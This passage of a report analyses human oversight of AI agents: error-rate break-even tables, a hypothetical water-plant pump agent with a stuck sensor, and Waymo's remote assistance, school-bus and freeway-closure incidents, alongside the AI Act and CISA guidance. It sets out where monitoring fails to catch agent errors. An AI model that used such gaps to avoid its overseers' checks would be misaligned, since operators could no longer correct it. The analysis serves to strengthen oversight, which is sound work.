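| Share of the AI's errors that the overseer catches | How much lower the AI's error rate must be |
|---|---|
| 80% (as in AI-assisted code) | 42.5% |
| 66.9% (as in code participants had never seen) | 65% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 0% | 88.5% |

As the last row shows, an AI with an error rate more than 88.5% below the person's would let through fewer errors with nobody checking than she does when she checks her own work. But the share of errors caught is likely to fall as the AI improves, because it will probably stop making obvious mistakes before subtle ones, and Dissanayake's participants were much worse at catching silent defects. The AI's error rate would then have to be lower still to let through as few errors as she does. If the AI takes twice as many actions, its error rate has to be 71% lower to let through the same number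 of errors, although it may also get twice as much done.

Errors differ in how much harm they do as well. Suppose the AI eliminates most minor errors but makes just as many severe ones, each as harmful as 100 minor ones. All the numbers here are invented except the catch rates:

| Per 10,000 actions | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors made | 190 | 40 |
| Severe errors made | 10 | 10 |
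| Minor errors uncaught | 21.9 | 8 |
| Severe errors uncaught | 1.15 | 2 |
| Total harm, in minor errors | 137 | 208 |

This AI makes 75% fewer errors, far beyond the break-even point, but still causes about 50% more harm. An AI that avoided severe errors but made more trivial ones could cause less harm despite a higher error rate. Rabanser and colleagues measure the frequency and severity of violations separately for this reason. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would overstate the reliability of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

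The case for the more accurate AI is strong for routine work whose errors are small, easy to count and easy to undo, and a company can check that case against its own records. The case is weaker where a single severe error outweighs thousands of successes, because such errors are too rare to measure and any figure for how often the overseer catches them is usually a guess.

Oversight can also have purposes other than reducing errors. *Don't blame me* (2026) accepts that overseers may need less understanding when the aim is only better performance. But on the usual philosophical account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she helped to cause it and understood the situation well enough. If oversight is meant to ensure that somebody can answer for an agent's decisions, the overseer must therefore understand those decisions, however accurate the agent is.

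The error rate may also depend on the overseers. Companies commonly train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight. If overseers approve mistakes they don't recognise, a later model could learn to repeat them. The formula also leaves out what happens after an error gets through. Somebody has to find it and repair the damage, so the same number of uncaught errors can cause much longer outages if the team no longer knows how its system works.

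## Human oversight of AI agents in vehicles, plants and infrastructure

A software team that doesn't understand its own system takes longer to repair it but usually can, as when Alexey Grigorev recovered his database. An AI agent that drives a car or runs a pump can cause physical damage that can't be undone, and there may be only seconds to prevent a collision.

### What AI does in physical systems

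Driverless cars are the clearest case of AI operating equipment on its own. In February 2026, Alphabet's self-driving company Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week with about 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Software makes the driving decisions, and remote staff give advice only when a car requests it.

AI seems to have less independence in water plants, power grids and factories. The best description comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in total. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. Some of the controllers closest to the machinery run small prediction models that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Most of the other AI in a plant only advises operators,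 by warning them about odd sensor readings, predicting when a machine will need maintenance, or recommending settings. Language models and AI agents mostly work in the business offices, on data exported from the plant.

The guidance also covers AI that updates control logic, the rules a controller follows to run its equipment. If an agent rewrites those rules, its changes affect the machinery every time the rules run, perhaps months after anyone last looked at them. The agencies' list, published in December 2025, includes potential uses as well as established ones, so agents may now control equipment more directly than they did then.

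### Why physical action is harder to oversee

CISA and its partners advise caution with AI that directly controls equipment because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They also warn that AI can make the parts of a plant more dependent on each other, so that one failure sets off others. A programmer can often stop everything while she works out what happened, but stopping a physical system can itself be dangerous, as when a driverless car halts in a fast lane and obstructs the traffic behind it.

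One advantage of overseeing physical systems is that their readings have to agree with each other. If more water leaves a tank than enters it, the level must fall, whatever the display shows. An operator who understands this can check the agent without relying on it.

### Four ways to oversee a water plant

Suppose an agent controls the pumps that fill a town's water tank. The tank holds 2,000 cubic metres, and the agent slows the pumps when the tank is nearly full. Just after the agent has slowed them, the level sensor sticks at 80%. The town draws 500 cubic metres an hour and the pumps supply only 100, but the agent keeps them slow because the sensor still reads 80%. The tank will be empty in four hours. Pressure in the pipes will then drop, which can let dirty water leak in from the surrounding soil.

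On another day, the agent abruptly stops a large pump. The moving water creates a pressure wave that can burst the pipe within seconds.

The table compares four ways for an operator to oversee this agent. The figures are invented, and they assume a separate float switch that sounds an alarm when the tank is down to 10%.

| What the operator does | What she must understand | Time to save the tank | Time to save the pipe |
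|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | What a proposed change will do to the plant | Four hours, but no request arrives to alert her | As long as the pump can wait |
| Watches live | What the plant is doing and should do next | Four hours | None |
| Handles exceptions | How to find a fault she hasn't been following | 30 minutes after the alarm | None |
| Reviews afterwards | Why the agent and the plant behaved as they did | None | None |

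Only an operator who approves each action can protect the pipe, by refusing the abrupt stop. She has to know that a large pump must slow down gradually. The experiments in which doctors received wrong advice suggest that she would sometimes approve the stop even if she knew this. She could also tire of the requests, since an agent that proposes a change every five minutes needs 96 approvals in an eight-hour shift.

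Approval does nothing about the stuck sensor. The harm comes from a change that the agent fails to propose, so the operator has nothing to refuse. The mammogram readers in Taib's experiment had the same difficulty with cancers that the software didn't mark. To catch the fault, she would have to look at the plant itself and work out what the level should be doing:

expected change in stored water = (inflow − outflow) × time

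Over half an hour, the volume in the tank should change by (100 − 500) × 0.5 = −200 cubic metres, or a tenth of the tank. If the display still shows 80%, either the level sensor or a flow meter is wrong. An operator who knows only that 80% is a healthy level will miss the fault, while one who thinks to check the flows can find it with more than three hours to spare.

If she watches live, she has the same four hours, but a steady line looks like a plant that is running well. Bainbridge cited a half-hour limit on how long people can stay attentive to a quiet display, which is far shorter than a shift. In NASA's simulator, Boeing 747 pilots' minds wandered most when the autopilot was on.

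An operator who handles exceptions does other work until the agent or an alarm alerts her. The agent won't alert her to the stuck sensor, because its data look normal. When the float switch alarm sounds, she has half an hour to discover that the tank is nearly empty, although the display shows 80%. NASA's pilots faced a similar problem when their instruments gave false readings, and many didn't check the suspect instrument against another.

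Reviewing the records afterwards is too late to correct that morning's water, but it might prevent a repeat. The operator has to explain why the agent did nothing for hours. That is a debugging problem, and the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind on debugging. If an agent also wrote the control logic, the operator may be reading it for the first time.

A plant can combine these arrangements and add automatic protection. A limit on how fast pumps may change speed would protect the pipe without anyone having to act. Software could also compare the level with the flows every few minutes and call the operator when they disagree, so she learns about the sensor hours earlier. But someone has to understand the plant well enough to think of that check.

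### What Waymo's remote staff can see and do

Waymo uses people mainly to handle exceptions. It described their work in a letter of 17 February 2026, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), who was investigating how driverless car companies use remote staff. Nobody watches the cars continuously. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an available worker certified for that type of question. The worker can view video from the car's outside cameras and typically answers within seconds, then becomes available for other requests.

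Waymo's cars send staff requests that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Staff can also indicate that lanes are closed or ask the car to use a particular lane, according to a Waymo explainer quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*. Staff can't steer the car, which keeps driving while it waits for an answer, usually resolves the question before one comes, and can reject the advice. A Waymo tool lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February they had used it only in training.

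About 70 people were on duty at any time for those 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At that ratio, Waymo couldn't switch to live watching without hiring many more people. Staff at other companies have different powers. Zoox's staff can see the car's planned actions, and Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

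Waymo's arrangement avoids one of the problems Bainbridge described, that operators get too little practice as automation improves. Its cars request help less often per mile as they improve, but staff answer requests from the whole fleet and Waymo adjusts their numbers, so each person can still get plenty of practice, though they may see fewer easy cases. Emergencies are rarer than ordinary requests, and a senior team in the US handles them. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

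Waymo retrains and recertifies its staff every six months, and the training includes simulations built from recorded events. But none of the seven companies that Markey questioned would disclose how often remote staff step in, so outsiders can't work out how much practice those staff get from real interventions.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but a remote assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. There was no crash. These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which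 doesn't yet give a cause.

The assistant's error looks more like a failure to see the school bus's signals or pay attention to them than a gap in understanding, since anyone with a driving licence should know what they mean. The assistant may have had a poor view or answered too quickly. Waymo judges its staff on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage haste, but nothing in the NTSB's account shows that it did so here. Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated video, but neither seems likely. The Waymo staff without US licences work in the Philippines, and the typical delay from a US centre is 0.15 seconds, too short to matter with a stationary bus.

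The incident also shows a limit to the car's ability to reject bad advice. In an example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross it. The car in Austin had requested help because it was uncertain about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The arrangement works best when the person and the car can each catch the other's mistakes, but here only the person could resolve the uncertainty.

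### The November freeway restrictions

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get around a "traffic break", in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026)).

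It is unclear whether any of these cars requested help. If none did, the remote staff's knowledge that the lanes were closed made no difference, because a person who handles exceptions hears only about situations that the machine detects as exceptions. The stuck level sensor causes the same problem in the water plant.

If the cars did send requests for help, the staff had little time to answer. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 29 metres a second, so it would travel 145 metres during a five-second wait. Waymo says remote advice isn't meant for avoiding collisions.

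Reviewing earlier incidents hadn't solved the problem either. Waymo cars had driven into construction zones on 18 May, and restrictions and corrective measures followed. In June, after at least 13 such incidents, the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix the software (ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026)). Engineers had months to study what went wrong, far longer than any remote assistant gets, but cars still entered a closure in November. The engineers may have misunderstood the fault, or they may have understood it but made a repair that didn't cover every kind of closure.

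This time, Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide, a service it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California will lift its restriction once Waymo shows that its corrections work.

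Withdrawing the cars from freeways was a good fallback because it needed no human driving skill and they could still use city streets. A water company can't stop supplying a town while it fixes its software, so it needs people or simpler automation that can take over.

The restrictions also don't show that Waymo would be safer if people watched every car. According to the company's letter, its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes in their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers in the same areas. The incidents show that more understanding would help in predicting which situations a car won't recognise as unusual.

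### What the rules require

If the pump agent were in the EU and counted as high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act would require its provider to let the operator understand its limitations, such as its reliance on a single level sensor. But Article 14 concerns the AI, and the operator would also have to understand the plant to know that the level should be falling. The Act also requires a safe way to stop the agent. A stop button might not be enough, because the tank would keep emptying if the pumps stayed at their slow setting. A safe stop would have to return the pumps to a sensible setting.

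The Act doesn't yet require anyone to design high-risk AI, such as a pump agent, so that its operator can understand it. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirement for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

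The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, but it deals more directly with operators' skill. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety information that it misses. They cite no study for this. They recommend training operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as temperature, vibration or their own senses. This is sound advice for the stuck sensor, because an operator could look in the tank.

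The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Conventional automation is less demanding for the operator. A simple controller that ran the pumps on a timer would waste some electricity, but it would give her time to find the fault. Manual control works only if she can still run the pumps herself, and the agencies don't specify in the guidance how often she should practise.

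It does say that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their training. That is probably too optimistic if they only approve what the AI proposes. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, even the students who reviewed an agent's edits file by file understood their program less well than the average student who had written one. An operator who sets the pumps herself one day a week would probably keep more skill than one who approves settings every day, though none of the experiments described above tested this.

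The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems, and that companies should limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. Where AI does change control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person must step in. This would let a person concentrate on a few important decisions and leave routine ones to software.

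On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement with four safeguards. The first is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham was mainly concerned with AI that improves itself without human direction, but this safeguard would apply equally to AI that runs a water plant.

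The proposal doesn't explain how people would keep the skill to notice or correct errors. The announcement also promises tougher cybersecurity rules for energy and water companies, including a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Those rules might help keep attackers out of a company's pump controls, but they wouldn't help an operator notice a stuck sensor.

### Which findings carry over

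Waymo tests its staff's knowledge and skill before certifying them, and an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, reviewed its training in 2025. But neither Waymo's letter nor Zoox's includes any test results. Findings from other jobs can partly make up for the missing results, though some apply much better than others.

Pilots are the closest match for plant operators. Both have formal training, supervise equipment that usually works, and may have to take over quickly. Pilots were found to lose rarely used procedures and diagnostic skills faster than handling skills, so plant operators probably do too. This finding applies less well to Waymo's remote staff, who answer short questions all day and never take over the driving.

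The experiment with licensed nuclear crews applies most directly to plants because it was set in a control room. The crews handled a stuck valve about equally well however much of the procedure was automated. This gives some reassurance about equipment faults that occur while an agent is working properly, but none about the stuck level sensor, where the agent acts on a false reading and the operator has to realise that the reading is wrong.

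The programming experiments apply mainly to engineers who maintain control logic. If an agent writes the rules for the pumps, these engineers will probably find it harder to explain what each rule is for than if they had written the rules themselves. Operators who never wrote the rules don't lose understanding in this way. They understand the plant from running it, so the effect on their understanding depends on how much of that work the agent takes over.

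Experiments with doctors show that experienced people can overlook what a machine overlooks, and the same is likely true of operators. But a mammogram is a single set of images, whereas a plant keeps producing evidence. The longer a sensor stays stuck, the more obviously its readings disagree with the flows, and eventually customers will complain. An operator therefore gets repeated chances to notice a slow fault, but may get none with a fast one.

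The percentages from these studies don't apply to other settings, because they depend on how often the AI was wrong, how hard its errors were to see, and whether people expected them. A water company would need its own figures. After its operators had overseen an agent for several months, the company could pause a plant simulator without warning, hide the displays, and ask them what the tank level would be in half an hour and how they would tell if the sensor was wrong. It could then compare their answers with those of operators at a similar plant without an agent. Waymo could run a similar test with the recorded events it already uses for training, by stopping the playback and asking staff what the car will do next and which hazards it might not recognise.
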